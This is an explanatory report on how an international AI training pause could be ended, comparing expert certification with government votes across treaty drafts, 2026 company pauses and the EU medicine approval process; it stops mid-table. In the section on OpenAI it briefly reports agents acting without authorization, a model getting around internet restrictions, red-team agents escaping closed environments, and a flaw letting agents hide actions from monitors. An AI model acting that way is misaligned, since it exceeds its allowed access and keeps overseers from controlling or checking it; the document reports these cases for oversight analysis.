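# Separating technical certification from the political vote to resume AI training

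## What are the two approvals, and what does each one decide?

A pause on frontier AI training is a period in which developers stop training models more powerful than the ones they already have. Training is the long computation that sets a model's internal parameters. Proposals for a pause generally still allow inference, which means running a finished model to answer questions or write code. The idea of a pause became widely known in March 2023, when, according to Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, more than 1,000 researchers and technology experts signed an open letter calling on laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months.

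Nautilus reported in November 2026 that the governments of the United States and China had so far refused to slow AI through regulation, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) places the international proposals at "the conceptual or early negotiation stage". Companies have briefly held back on their own. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reported that Anthropic had delayed the first and largest stage of training its next model until at least January, and that OpenAI had delayed training its most powerful models in September. Neither company proposes a general stop. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and argues for slowing it instead. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as moderating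 the time at which AIs above a given capability level appear, so a pause is a form of pacing in which the pace is temporarily zero.

### The training cap

States that agree on a pause need a limit that inspectors can check. Drafters tend to limit computation, although capability would be the more natural thing to limit, because nobody has yet specified levels of capability in a way that would hold up against parties trying to get around them, as Finke (2026) points out in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*. Computation is counted in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single piece of arithmetic on numbers stored in the computer's version of scientific notation. A training cap is the most FLOP that an agreement allows for training an AI model.

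The most detailed draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), prohibits training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and does not restrict smaller ones. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took roughly 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, four times the limit. The draft also counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as training, so developers can't easily avoid the limits by building a small model and then using those methods to make it more capable.

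A cap of this kind becomes less effective as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of capability by a factor of three each year. On that trend, a run just under the cap two years into the pause would produce a model that would have needed nine times as much computation at the start. Scher and colleagues therefore add restrictions on research, and Finke says that a compute limit alone will not halt progress.

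### Why resuming is a decision of its own

Resumption means raising or removing the training cap after a pause, all at once or in steps. Finke expects a series of gradual increases and notes that a large enough increase would amount to ending the agreement.

The decision to resume training requires different evidence from the decision to stop. States can agree to stop because they do not know how dangerous the next model will be. To resume, they need positive grounds for thinking that the danger has shrunk, and they will not have those when they sign the agreement to stop. Older treaties offer little help. Finke reviewed arms-control and environmental agreements from the Washington Naval Treaty to the Paris Agreement and found none with criteria that would end the treaty once met. Their exit clauses mostly cover states that want to leave before the goal has been reached.

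The situation at the end of a pause also differs from the one at its beginning, because chips keep accumulating. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) illustrates this with an economic model of a single AI laboratory. In Gan's scenario, the laboratory's computing power doubles every six months and half of it goes into capability research. A laboratory that starts a year late has four times the computing power, so it can follow its original research schedule with an eighth of it. Gan wants the spare capacity to go into safety research, but a laboratory free to spend it on capability would advance faster than it could have before the pause.

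Waiting has risks of its own. Gan separates the danger of training a stronger model with unknown properties from the danger of using existing models. A pause removes the first danger while it lasts, but the second continues. A pause also gives rivals time to catch up. Gan cites an AI Futures Project estimate that the leading country's closest competitor would need about a year to do so if the leader halted. An agreement that includes the competitor reduces this risk but does not eliminate it while some capable state remains outside.

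### An example agreement

An invented case makes the division of labor easier to follow. Twelve states, among them all those whose companies train frontier models, have agreed on a training cap of 10²⁴ FLOP. Some years into the pause they consider raising it tenfold, to 10²⁵. That may sound drastic, but at a threefold gain a year from better algorithms it equals only about two years of ordinary progress. The agreement makes the increase depend on five resumption conditions:

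1. Inspectors can locate the AI chips in all twelve states and would detect a training run above the cap.
2. Methods for keeping a model to the goals its developers intend have worked on successive models for at least three years.
3. Paid testers, given a fixed number of hours, fail to get a model to help with a biological or cyber attack.
4. Developers can protect their model weights, the files that hold a trained model's parameters, against theft by a well-funded state.
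5. Each state has filed a plan for the job losses and other upheaval that stronger models may bring.

The list adapts suggestions from Scher and colleagues, who want a years-long record of solved alignment problems and strong controls on misuse, and from Finke, who describes the timed test by paid testers and the plan from each government. Anyone can check whether a government has filed a plan, but experts have to judge whether a method for controlling today's models will work on a stronger one.

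An independent technical panel judges whether the five conditions are met. The states appoint its fifteen specialists but may not instruct them. If at least eight specialists find that all five conditions are met, the panel issues a certificate. The states then hold a resumption vote on whether to raise the cap. Nine of the twelve must vote in favor, so any four can block the increase. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), a plan for a single AI project with a supervising board, recommends simple majorities for reversible decisions and supermajorities for those that may be irreversible. The resumption vote requires a supermajority because, although the states can lower the cap again later, they cannot easily recall a model that someone has trained and copied in the meantime.

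The certificate establishes whether five conditions are met, and the vote decides whether to raise the cap. A government can accept the certificate in full and still vote no, perhaps because it thinks the benefits will go to two or three rich members. Another may doubt that the conditions are met but want to go ahead anyway, because a thirteenth state outside the agreement is building data centers. Requiring both the certificate and the vote before training resumes is called a two-key design, after the missile launch rooms in which two officers must each turn a key.

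### Five ways to join the approvals

There are five main arrangements for combining the panel and the vote, and the same panel can be powerless under one and decisive under another.

- Advisory opinion, then a free decision: the states must consider the panel's finding but may depart from it, roughly as in the European Union's procedure for approving medicines. Example: the panel reports that condition 3 is not met, and nine states raise the cap regardless, with written reasons.
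- Double consent: either body can block. This is the two-key design proper. Example: the panel certifies all five conditions, only eight states vote in favor, and the cap stays at 10²⁴.
- Automatic trigger: the certificate lifts the restriction without a further vote. Example: the panel certifies on a Monday, and from Tuesday laboratories may train up to 10²⁵ FLOP.
- Conditions first, certificate later: during the pause the states vote on what must be true before the cap can rise, and the panel later judges whether it is true. Example: nine states adopt the five conditions in the second year, and the panel's certificate in the fifth year raises the cap.
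- A certificate that changes the majority: the states can act with or without the panel, but need more votes without it. Example: seven votes suffice to raise the cap if the panel has certified, and eleven if it has not.

Voting on the conditions first also ends in an automatic trigger, but the states commit themselves later. Negotiators write the conditions for a fully automatic trigger into the founding treaty, before anyone has seen a pause at work. States that vote later can use what the first years have taught them, which is why Finke favors a later vote of this sort. But conditions approved in advance can still become outdated. On the threefold yearly trend, the 10²⁵ FLOP that the states approved in the second year would by the fifth year train a model that would have needed 27 times as much when they voted. That is a much larger increase than the one they agreed to.

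### Where the two bodies part ways

Each of the two bodies can say yes or no, so there are four possible outcomes. The table lists them for the example agreement, which uses double consent.

| Panel | States | Training cap | What remains in dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Rises to 10²⁵ FLOP | Nothing between the two bodies |
| No | No | Stays at 10²⁴ FLOP | Nothing between the two bodies |
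| Yes | No | Stays at 10²⁴ FLOP | Whether the states have good reasons outside the five conditions |
| No | Yes | Stays at 10²⁴ FLOP | Whether the panel is too strict or the states are brushing a danger aside |

The hard cases are those in which the panel and the states disagree. Double consent keeps the cap in place in both cases, but the risks differ. If the panel says yes and the states say no, the risk is wrongful delay, in which training stays paused although the conditions have been met. If the panel says no and at least nine states want to go ahead, the risk is false resumption, in which training restarts although the conditions have not been met. In that second case, the blocked majority also has a motive to leave the agreement and resume training without any certificate.

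When the panel and the states disagree, the states prevail if the panel's opinion is advisory, and the panel prevails if its certification automatically raises the cap. If certification instead changes the majority the states need, the result depends on the vote count. Ten states in favor would then be enough to raise the cap only if the panel has certified. The two bodies can also both approve and be wrong, if they relied on the same flawed test.

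Either body may also fail to decide or to reach its majority. Six panel members might find the conditions met, six might disagree, and three might want another year of data. A default rule determines what happens then. In the example agreement, the cap stays in place, which favors whoever wants the pause to last.

### The case for splitting the decision, and the case against

One reason for a separate certificate is that a foreign minister cannot tell whether testers tried hard enough to break a safeguard, while a panel can demand the logs and have the test run again. A certificate also keeps the factual question out of negotiations, where governments trade votes and a state whose own laboratory is eager to resume has reason to find the conditions met whether or not they are. Finke expects companies with money at stake to put substantial effort into satisfying a condition whatever its purpose,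 and warns that others may work to keep restrictions in place after safe development has become possible. A state can still vote its interests, but it can no longer present them as a technical finding. The split also leaves a public record, so if a model trained after resumption causes a disaster, investigators can see whether the panel misjudged a condition or the states overrode a warning. The company delays of 2026 left no such record. The blog Tech Trenches, in *Same Song, New Ticker*, objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date of the training run it postponed, and that the company alone decides when its security work is ready. According to Amodei, Anthropic has begun to work with outside evaluators who have employee-like access, which answers part of the complaint about checking but not the one about who decides.

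But having two bodies can make it easier for both to avoid responsibility. Panel members who know that a vote will follow may let a doubtful case through, governments may then vote yes because the experts did, and after a disaster each can blame the other. Two procedures also take longer than one, which does harm if existing models remain dangerous or a state outside the agreement is catching up. The objection about power is harder to answer, since eight unelected people could hold twelve governments to a cap that all twelve want to raise. Finke sees how such a dispute could arise in good faith, because a government may weigh mass unemployment against the risk of losing control of AI differently from the experts, or may be more or less cautious. Finke argues that states that foresee this will regard the council as a limit on their sovereignty and will be less likely to join. The reply that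 the experts know better is weakest on alignment, the most important condition. Gan observes that nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research provides, so the panel would be relying on its judgment, and a veto based on judgment is harder to defend to an elected government than one based on measurement.

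## Who would decide on resuming in the proposed AI agreements, and who decided in 2026?

Rules for resuming frontier training after an agreed pause exist only in drafts. Most of these drafts' detail concerns stopping, but some also address resuming, with proposals ranging from giving two governments a veto each to letting experts decide alone. In practice, two companies held back training in 2026, and each decided by itself when to resume.

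### The MIRI draft: two governments and a technical body

Scher and colleagues wrote their draft agreement at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to keep anyone from building artificial superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks) until the dangers are under control. The draft divides the work between two bodies. A Coalition Technical Body locates AI chips, checks how their owners use them and maintains the technical definitions. An Executive Council governs the agreement, with the United States and China as its only initial members. Other governments may join the agreement without joining the Council. The Council can invite some of them into its debates and share sensitive information with them, but they cannot vote.

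Only the Director-General, who heads the technical body, can propose raising the training cap, and either Council member, Washington or Beijing, can veto the proposal. This is close to double consent, except that the Director-General can propose a higher cap without finding that any condition holds, whereas the panel in the example agreement must judge whether five conditions are met.

The Director-General also depends on the governments more than the panel's specialists do. The Council appoints the Director-General for four years, can renew the term once, and can recall them. Because the Council acts only by consensus, one government can't dismiss a Director-General alone, but it can refuse a second term. If both governments want to raise the cap and the Director-General resists, they can appoint someone more willing, so the technical body is unlikely to hold out against both governments,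 though it can hold out against one.

Scher and colleagues let the Director-General change the cap immediately, without the Council's approval, if waiting would pose a security risk. To last longer than thirty days, the change needs that approval, which either government can refuse.

This power lets the Director-General respond to a sudden technical advance. The transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, cut the computation needed for a given level of capability by a factor of 7.2, according to an estimate that Scher and colleagues cite. If researchers found something comparable during the pause, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would produce a model that used to take 7.2 × 10²⁴. The Director-General could compensate the same day by cutting the cap to about 1.4 × 10²³. If China approved the cut thirty days later and the United States did not, the cap would return to 10²⁴, and developers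 could legally train models much more capable than the two governments had in mind when they signed. A single government would in effect have allowed training to resume without any vote to do so.

### Single training runs

Many decisions under the MIRI draft would concern individual runs, which have different rules from the cap. Before a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the responsible state must report the training code, the data and an estimate of the total computation. An American and a Chinese inspector, both present at the facility, must then approve the run in writing, and either can refuse or demand changes. This rule also requires two approvals, but both come from governments. The technical body can deny a run if it does not get enough access to the data, and it maintains the list of permitted training methods.

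Once a run has started, the technical body has the stronger position. It can order a pause if the model shows worrying abilities or behavior, and the pause lasts until the technical body considers it safe to continue. A state that discovers a run above the limits must halt and report it, and the developer may resume only with the technical body's approval. A chip factory that inspectors cannot monitor must stop making AI chips until the technical body declares that acceptable monitoring is in place. In these cases the technical body can lift the restriction without a vote, although each Council member can veto its decisions.

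The technical body can also exempt activities that the Director-General considers safe, such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology. An exempt run may exceed 10²⁴ FLOP under supervision. This creates a second route to resumption, because a government that can't get the cap raised might ask for a generous exemption instead. If the Director-General agreed, only the other government's veto could block it. The agreement would have to limit the size or purpose of exemptions to prevent governments from using them to bypass the vote on the cap.

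Ending the halt altogether is a larger step than changing the cap, and Scher and colleagues leave its details open. The conditions they suggest are a record of solved alignment problems, controls on misuse, an established consensus that methods for aligning superintelligence work, and a globally monitored AI project that proceeds with caution. The last condition could give one state an unplanned veto, because a state whose participation is required could keep the cap in place by staying out. Finke observes that such a state would gain considerable influence over how long the restrictions last.

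### Majority votes instead of vetoes

Two months earlier, in September 2025, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI had published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The draft treaty that accompanied it relied instead on majority votes.

Under a majority rule, no single government could block a decision. That makes it easier to raise the cap over one reluctant member, and also to lower it when an algorithm improves, which the two-member Council could fail to do. But the United States or China could lose a vote about its own AI industry. Scher and colleagues want power in the agreement to reflect the fact that no agreement works without those two countries. They also think an agreement can respond faster if few parties must consent to a change, and they expect other powerful states to join only if it suits their security and economic interests.

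Whether majority voting or a veto is better depends on what an outvoted great power would do. Majority voting avoids deadlock if that country would accept the result. If it would leave instead, a veto only formalizes power it already has, and a treaty without one might lose the member it most needs. Vetoes also make deadlock more likely as the Council grows, because the MIRI rules give one to every new member.

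### Finke's proposal: agree on the conditions later

The MIRI rules specify who can change the cap but leave the conditions for later. Finke concentrates on the conditions, assumes the parties are the NATO countries and China, and recommends a five-year agreement. During those five years, the parties establish an organization that proposes conditions for relaxing the cap and will judge whether developers and governments have met them. The conditions must cover AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe damage to society. If the parties cannot agree on the conditions within five years, they may agree to extend the agreement by two years, or terminate it.

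In this form, states vote on the conditions first and experts issue the certificate later. Finke models it on the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, in which governments committed themselves to research because they were not yet sure enough to commit to specific measures. Finke partly reverses that order for AI. Because AI develops much faster than the ozone layer thinned, the restrictions apply from the start, and only the conditions for lifting them are decided later.

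Finke also considers a simpler arrangement, in which relaxing the restrictions takes only the approval of a council of AI safety experts that meets regularly. In Finke's scenario, no state can switch off another's AI chips, so little besides reputation keeps a great power from violating the agreement. A good-faith disagreement between governments and the council could therefore break it. Governments are also likely to revise their views about AI faster than their views on other policies, and a government that has changed its mind but cannot overrule the council may find it easiest to violate the treaty. Finke sees a further advantage in letting the parties accept or reject the conditions. Finke expects some parties to fear AI more than others, so requiring their agreement guards against conditions that are too lax or too strict.

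The strength of this argument depends on how much governments fear AI. Finke recalls that states accepted International Atomic Energy Agency inspections, which gave an international body an unprecedented degree of control, because they strongly believed that nuclear war would be intolerable. A stronger belief in AI risk would likewise make sovereignty less important to them. Governments alarmed enough to stop frontier training might be willing to let experts decide on alignment, even if they kept questions such as unemployment for themselves.

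Finke compares possible rules for relaxing a cap by four standards: how accurately they track the danger, how easily the parties can verify them, how much sovereignty they preserve and whether earlier treaties offer a precedent. Accuracy counts most, followed by sovereignty. A fixed time limit scores high on verification and precedent but low on accuracy, because a date has no connection with the danger. A rule based on progress in safety research and in society's preparations scores high on accuracy but low on precedent. Agreeing on the conditions later scores high on sovereignty but gets no grade for accuracy or verification, since both depend on conditions that nobody has written yet. Finke recommends combining the three in a rule that sets a deadline, leaves the conditions to the parties and requires those conditions to concern preparedness.

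Finke points out that with a fixed deadline like this one, developers who are confident that the agreement will lapse can spend its last years preparing to train, and everyone who wants to influence the governments knows when to apply pressure. Requiring unanimity makes this worse. NATO has 32 members, so with China there would be 33 parties, and any of them could refuse the conditions. If the extension also needs the consent of all 33, a government that wants to resume training can refuse the conditions and then the extension, and the agreement ends without any finding about safety. Finke also allows for a treaty that names a smaller group of states whose agreement is enough, which would keep the most impatient member from ending the pause on its own.

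Finke would also let individual states withdraw on four months' notice if they can point to extraordinary events. The notice period is based on a scenario in which a state outside the agreement acquires enough chips for a training run at the cap and starts to build the data center. The fastest construction of such a facility so far took about four months, so the members would have roughly that long to respond. The notice is rather short, at the 28th percentile compared with 86 other international agreements. A state that withdraws could resume training without a certificate or a vote, whatever rule the others follow. For that reason, and because withdrawals from earlier arms treaties were so contentious, Finke would drop the clause if no outside state had a realistic chance of building frontier AI.

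### Scientific consensus and public consent

Some proposals name two kinds of approval without saying who gives them. The Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025, which Scher and colleagues quote, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence that would last until scientists broadly agree that developers will proceed safely and keep control of the result, and until the project has strong public buy-in. Tens of thousands of people signed it, including researchers and public figures. The campaign group PauseAI asks for a pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4 until developers know how to build them safely and can keep them under democratic control.

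Both demands set two conditions, one about safety and one about public approval, and a treaty would have to turn each into a procedure. Finke suggests surveying AI experts in the United States and China about the risks and the best ways to address them, but expects that such a survey would currently produce contradictory answers and no clear majority. If a survey were the test of scientific consensus, that condition would be far from met. Public buy-in is even harder to define, because a vote by governments does not establish it. In the example agreement, nine governments could raise the cap even if most of their citizens opposed it. A treaty that followed the Statement literally would also need to involve parliaments, referendums or at least opinion polls.

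The Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which Scholefield and colleagues proposed in 2025, relies more on experts. Developers whose training exceeds a compute threshold would undergo audits, and an international network of AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models, could pause development if it found the risks unacceptable. Since the institutes' judgment would start the pause, a change in their judgment would presumably end it without a vote of states, which puts this treaty near the automatic trigger. Unlike the others, it lets training continue until the institutes object, whereas the MIRI draft keeps training above the cap illegal until somebody permits it.

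The table compares the rules that are specific enough to apply.

| Decision | Who must agree | What happens otherwise | Closest form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raising the cap, Scher and colleagues | Technical body proposes, neither the US nor China vetoes | Cap stays at 10²⁴ FLOP | Double consent |
| Urgent change of the cap, Scher and colleagues | Director-General alone, then both governments | Old cap returns after thirty days | A decision by experts that expires |
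| Run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, Scher and colleagues | American and Chinese inspectors | Run does not start | Double consent, with governments holding both keys |
| Restart of a halted illegal run, Scher and colleagues | Technical body, subject to a veto | Run stays halted | Automatic trigger with a veto |
| Conditions for relaxing the cap, Finke | New organization proposes, the parties accept | Two more years, or the agreement ends | Conditions first, certificate later |

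### The objection that there is no exit plan

Critics complain that pause treaties explain how to stop but not how to start again. Finke accepts much of this criticism. Early proposals focused on the restrictions themselves, so how to relax or end an agreement has received little attention. Some people see the lack of consensus on this as an obstacle to any treaty. A government that gives up the expected gains from stronger AI has reason to ask what conditions would end the pause.

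Scher and colleagues reply that nobody knows how hard alignment is, so a five-year pause might substantially reduce the danger but still be too short. They would rather prepare for a long halt, which world leaders could end early, than for a short one that leaves too little time. Even if researchers solved alignment quickly, governments would probably want years to deal with misuse, unemployment and the concentration of power. A more optimistic view is that AI systems will soon do alignment research themselves, so a brief pause would be enough. Scher and colleagues call relying on this an irresponsible gamble, because the early systems capable of such research may themselves be out of control. People who hold the optimistic view will want an exit date, which those who share MIRI's doubts will see as a danger. This disagreement would come up in any negotiation over the conditions for resuming.

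A treaty could be ended even if it had no exit clause, as some people would prefer because they think nobody should ever develop certain levels of AI. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which Finke quotes, the parties to any treaty can end it at any time if they all consent. In rare cases, a state may also invoke a fundamental change of circumstances, and Finke thinks an outside state with a realistic chance of overtaking the members could count as one. If a pause agreement doesn't mention resumption, then, member governments would normally all have to consent to end it, but no technical certification would be required.

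The MIRI reply is persuasive about the date but weaker on the procedure, because uncertainty about when training can resume is no reason to leave open who decides. The procedure for changing the cap partly addresses this. But Scher and colleagues also foresee that leaders may have to weigh the risk of a secret project against the risk of giving up the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. Governments in that position would be choosing under pressure, possibly before any of the conditions had been met.

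### How OpenAI and Anthropic decided

Companies faced the question of restarting in 2026, before any states did. OpenAI paused several times. In July, after its AI agents had acted without authorization, it stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. OpenAI says it soon restored a more limited way of running code and then examined each workload. In August it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Other research continued. OpenAI presented the pause as an example of its commitment to slow or stop development whenever it finds that proceeding would pose an unacceptable safety risk.

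OpenAI set something like a resumption condition for its largest planned run, which would stay on hold while smaller runs tested the new safeguards and supplied more evidence of alignment. OpenAI restarted the run on August 28, according to its September post *Path to Astra*. An outsider could not apply a standard like "more evidence", and OpenAI itself decided when it had enough.

Another pause came in September, after a research model briefly got around restrictions on internet access. In a statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI said it had resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on October 1, eleven days after the pause began. The pause therefore started on September 20. In *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, Singh dated the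 incident to September 2, which would mean that OpenAI waited more than two weeks before pausing.

Before the restart, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its closed research environments. The agents found unknown flaws in the software, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI repaired the flaws, restricted its networks and strengthened its monitoring. It concluded that the tests had revealed no route to the internet that agents "could trivially exploit" while hiding their activity from its monitors. This conclusion does not exclude routes that take effort, and it does not address whether the models pursue the goals their developers intend.

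Three weeks later, on October 22, METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that evaluate AI safety, published findings from a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that they had found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them that it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes. Because the review took place before October 1, it does not show whether the weaknesses were still open on that date, which a certificate would have had to establish before training resumed. At most, the review resembles an advisory opinion published after the decision.

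Anthropic moved the start of pretraining, in which a model learns patterns from large amounts of data, from November 2026 to January 2027, a delay of at least six weeks that no particular incident prompted. Teknofilo's Spanish-language report *Anthropic retrasa el entrenamiento de su próxima IA para mejorar su seguridad* gives two aims: better protection for the model's weights, and behavior that matches the company's intentions more reliably. Anthropic transferred more than 100 additional employees to work such as security and oversight, and smaller experiments continued. The aims resemble two of the conditions in the example agreement, but they do not come with a test. Qatar Day's *Anthropic Delays Next AI Model Training to Strengthen Safety Measures* (2026) reported that the delay could run past January if the company does not make sufficient progress. Anthropic itself judges whether progress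 is sufficient.

The company also announced that, as an experiment, its researchers will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it to improve the capabilities of future models. They may use it for safety work during that time, once the company considers it safe for internal use. This waiting period has the same strengths and weaknesses as Finke's fixed time limit. Someone with access to the company's records could easily check whether it had waited 14 days, but the period ends whether or not anyone has learned that the model is dangerous.

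Competition limits how long a single company can wait. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. Six weeks is nearly a quarter of that, and Anthropic also has American rivals. Lotz reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic have acknowledged that slowing down puts them at a competitive disadvantage. A company that decides alone when to restart therefore has a commercial reason to find its own safeguards adequate. An independent certificate should remove this conflict of interest, though the conflict does not show that either company judged wrongly.

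Frontier developers already have conditions that a model must satisfy before release. Finke encourages them to develop these into conditions sufficient for going further, which governments could adopt in an international agreement. For the pauses of 2026, that would mean replacing phrases such as "more evidence of alignment" with a result that METR, or a panel of a dozen governments, could check.

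### What the companies ask of lawmakers

Both companies have proposed rules that would also bind others. In his essay of November 30, 2026, Amodei proposed legislation with risk assessments, access for outside examiners and a legal mechanism to halt development when a company does not meet safety conditions. Teknofilo points out that these are requests to legislators, whereas the delay and the 14-day experiment are Anthropic's commitments about its own work.

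Such a law would take the decision to stop out of the company's hands. It would probably also settle part of the decision to restart, because if failing to meet the conditions justifies the halt, a company that meets them has a strong claim to resume. The restart would then be close to automatic. Examiners would supply the evidence, and an official or a court would apply the law. Lotz adds that Amodei wants federal law to set minimum requirements in most areas and leave US states free to go further. A developer might then have to satisfy more than one authority before resuming, even without a treaty.

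Amodei does not expect legislatures to act quickly. *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the sentient tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. It notes that in four years AI models went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. Finke gives the parties longer than that to agree on conditions. The comparison is not quite fair to Finke, since a training cap would slow the models while the governments negotiated, but it helps explain why the companies have made their own rules in the meantime.

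OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published an essay on the same day as Amodei. According to Lotz, they proposed shared safety standards for increasingly powerful models and evolving limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. Outside testers could test models against the shared standards, though Lotz mentions no organization that would do so. The limits resemble a training cap that rises in steps, but they would apply to capability instead of computation. Someone would have to decide at each step that the limit can rise.

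## How does the EU separate scientific opinion from decision when it approves medicines?

The European Union approves many of its medicines in two stages. First, the Committee for Medicinal Products for Human Use (CHMP), a group of experts within the European Medicines Agency (EMA), judges the evidence and gives an advisory opinion. Then the European Commission, the EU's political executive, takes the decision, and the governments of the 27 member states vote on its draft. The Commission nearly always follows the CHMP's opinion, though it took many months to do so in two recent disputes, over an Alzheimer's drug and a muscular dystrophy drug.

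### How the experts reach an opinion

The European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 726/2004* (2004) governs the centralized procedure, which leads to a single authorization for the whole EU. Companies must use it for the kinds of medicine listed in an annex, such as biotechnology products and new treatments for neurodegenerative and rare diseases. They may also use it for some others, including medicines that are significant innovations.

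Each member state nominates a member of the CHMP, but may not give that member instructions that conflict with the scientific task. If the members can't agree, the majority's view becomes the opinion, and the minority's reasons appear beside it.

The CHMP has 210 days from a valid application to deliver its opinion, or 150 if it accepts a request for accelerated assessment. Analysis of the data must take at least 80 days, unless the two members who lead the assessment finish earlier. The clock stops whenever the CHMP asks the company for more information, so the process often takes longer. The CHMP can also have an official laboratory test the medicine and can require an inspection of the factory, unannounced if necessary.

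The burden of proof lies with the company. The law requires a refusal if the company has not "properly or sufficiently demonstrated" the medicine's quality, safety or efficacy, so the CHMP can recommend against a drug without showing that it is dangerous. The example agreement follows the same principle, because the training cap stays in place until the panel finds that the five conditions are met.

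The regulation keeps prices out of the authorization procedure and leaves them to the member states, along with the choice of which medicines their health systems will pay for. A government can therefore accept that a drug works, let the EU authorize it and still decline to pay for it. This takes some pressure off the scientific stage, because a health minister worried about cost can raise the matter in the national decision instead.

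A company that receives an unfavorable opinion can ask the CHMP to re-examine it. The company must give notice within 15 days of receiving the opinion and submit its detailed grounds within 60 days of receiving it. The CHMP then has another 60 days, with a new member leading the work. It can consider only the points the company raises and the data that existed when it adopted the first opinion. Only the applicant can request a re-examination, so a patients' group or government that thinks a favorable opinion is mistaken cannot, although a government can raise objections later. An AI agreement that copied this rule would give a second hearing before the panel to a developer refused permission to train, but not to people who feared the training.

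### The Commission's draft and the states' vote

The EMA must send the CHMP's final opinion to the Commission, the member states and the company within 15 days. The Commission then has 15 days to draft a decision. If the draft differs from the opinion, the Commission must attach a detailed explanation of the differences, which makes it easier to follow the experts than to depart from their opinion.

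Member states have 22 days to send written comments on the draft, or as few as five in urgent cases. A government that wants a full meeting must request one in writing and give detailed reasons. If the Commission considers that a government's comments raise an important new scientific or technical question that the opinion did not address, the chairman suspends the procedure and sends the application back to the EMA. A government can't get an application sent back merely by disagreeing with an answer the CHMP has already given.

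The states vote in a Standing Committee of government representatives, chaired by a Commission official who has no vote. The Commission must make its final decision within 15 days of receiving the committee's opinion. Together, these limits allow 67 days from the CHMP's opinion to the decision, and about nine months from the application, not counting days when the clock is stopped.

In routine cases governments vote in writing. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 182/2011* (2011), which sets the general rules for such committees, a government counts as agreeing unless it opposes the draft or explicitly abstains before the deadline. This lets uncontroversial medicines through without a meeting, because nobody has to organize support for them.

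### When neither side has a qualified majority

The Standing Committee needs a qualified majority to give an opinion for or against the Commission's draft. A qualified majority is at least 15 of the 27 governments, representing at least 65 percent of the EU's population. If neither side reaches it, the result is called "no opinion".

This happens easily when large states abstain. Germany, France, Italy and Spain together have well over half of the EU's population, so if all four abstain, neither supporters nor opponents can reach 65 percent. A draft can also fail with a clear majority of governments behind it, for example when twenty governments support it but represent only 60 percent of the population.

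If the Standing Committee gives "no opinion" on a draft that concerns the protection of human health, the Commission cannot adopt the draft at that stage. It can submit an amended draft within two months or refer the existing one to the Appeal Committee within one month. The Appeal Committee also consists of member state representatives, usually more senior ones, and applies the same voting rule. It normally meets two to six weeks after the referral and must give its opinion within two months.

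| Result of the vote on the Commission's draft | In the Standing Committee | In the Appeal Committee |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified majority in favor | Commission must adopt it | Commission must adopt it |
| Qualified majority against | Commission may not adopt it, but can amend it or appeal | Commission may not adopt it |
| No opinion | Commission may not adopt it, but can amend it or appeal | Commission may adopt it |

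A second "no opinion" therefore returns the decision to the Commission. The number of governments opposed has no legal effect at that stage. If 20 governments representing 60 percent of the population voted against a medicine on appeal, the Commission could still legally authorize it. For sensitive fields such as consumer health and food safety, the preamble to the European Union's 2011 regulation adds a softer restraint, under which the Commission will, as far as possible, avoid going against a "predominant position" among the governments.

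Member states vote on the Commission's draft, whether it proposes approval or refusal. If the Commission drafts a refusal and the states twice fail to reach a majority, the Commission can adopt the refusal. The default rule therefore favors the Commission's draft, which usually follows the opinion of the CHMP's experts.

Votes on genetically modified food and feed show how far governments can come to rely on this rule. Up to the Commission's review of the system in 2017, the states never reached a qualified majority for or against authorizing such products, either in the first committee or on appeal. The Commission had to decide each time, and governments that had abstained could let it take the blame. In February 2017 the Commission proposed changing how the Appeal Committee handles such cases, but the proposal stalled in negotiations between the EU institutions, according to Parltrack,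 a website that tracks EU legislation. Governments had little reason to hurry, since the existing rule spared them an unpopular vote.

### What the 2026 reform changes

The EU has replaced its medicines regulation. Loyens & Loeff's *EU Pharma Package Approved* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that the European Parliament adopted the reform on November 25, 2026, and that most of the new rules apply 24 months after entry into force. RAPS's *EU’s new pharmaceutical legislation to enter into force this month* (2026), from a professional society for regulatory specialists, gives the entry date as December 23, 2026, so the old time limits still apply to most decisions until December 2028.

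The largest time saving is in the scientific assessment, which falls from 210 to 180 days, according to *EU Pharma Package* by the lawyer Schröder (2026). The other changes are in the final compromise text of February 2026, the Council of the European Union's *Regulation laying down Union procedures for the authorisation and supervision* (2026).

| Step | Old limit | New limit |
|---|---|---|
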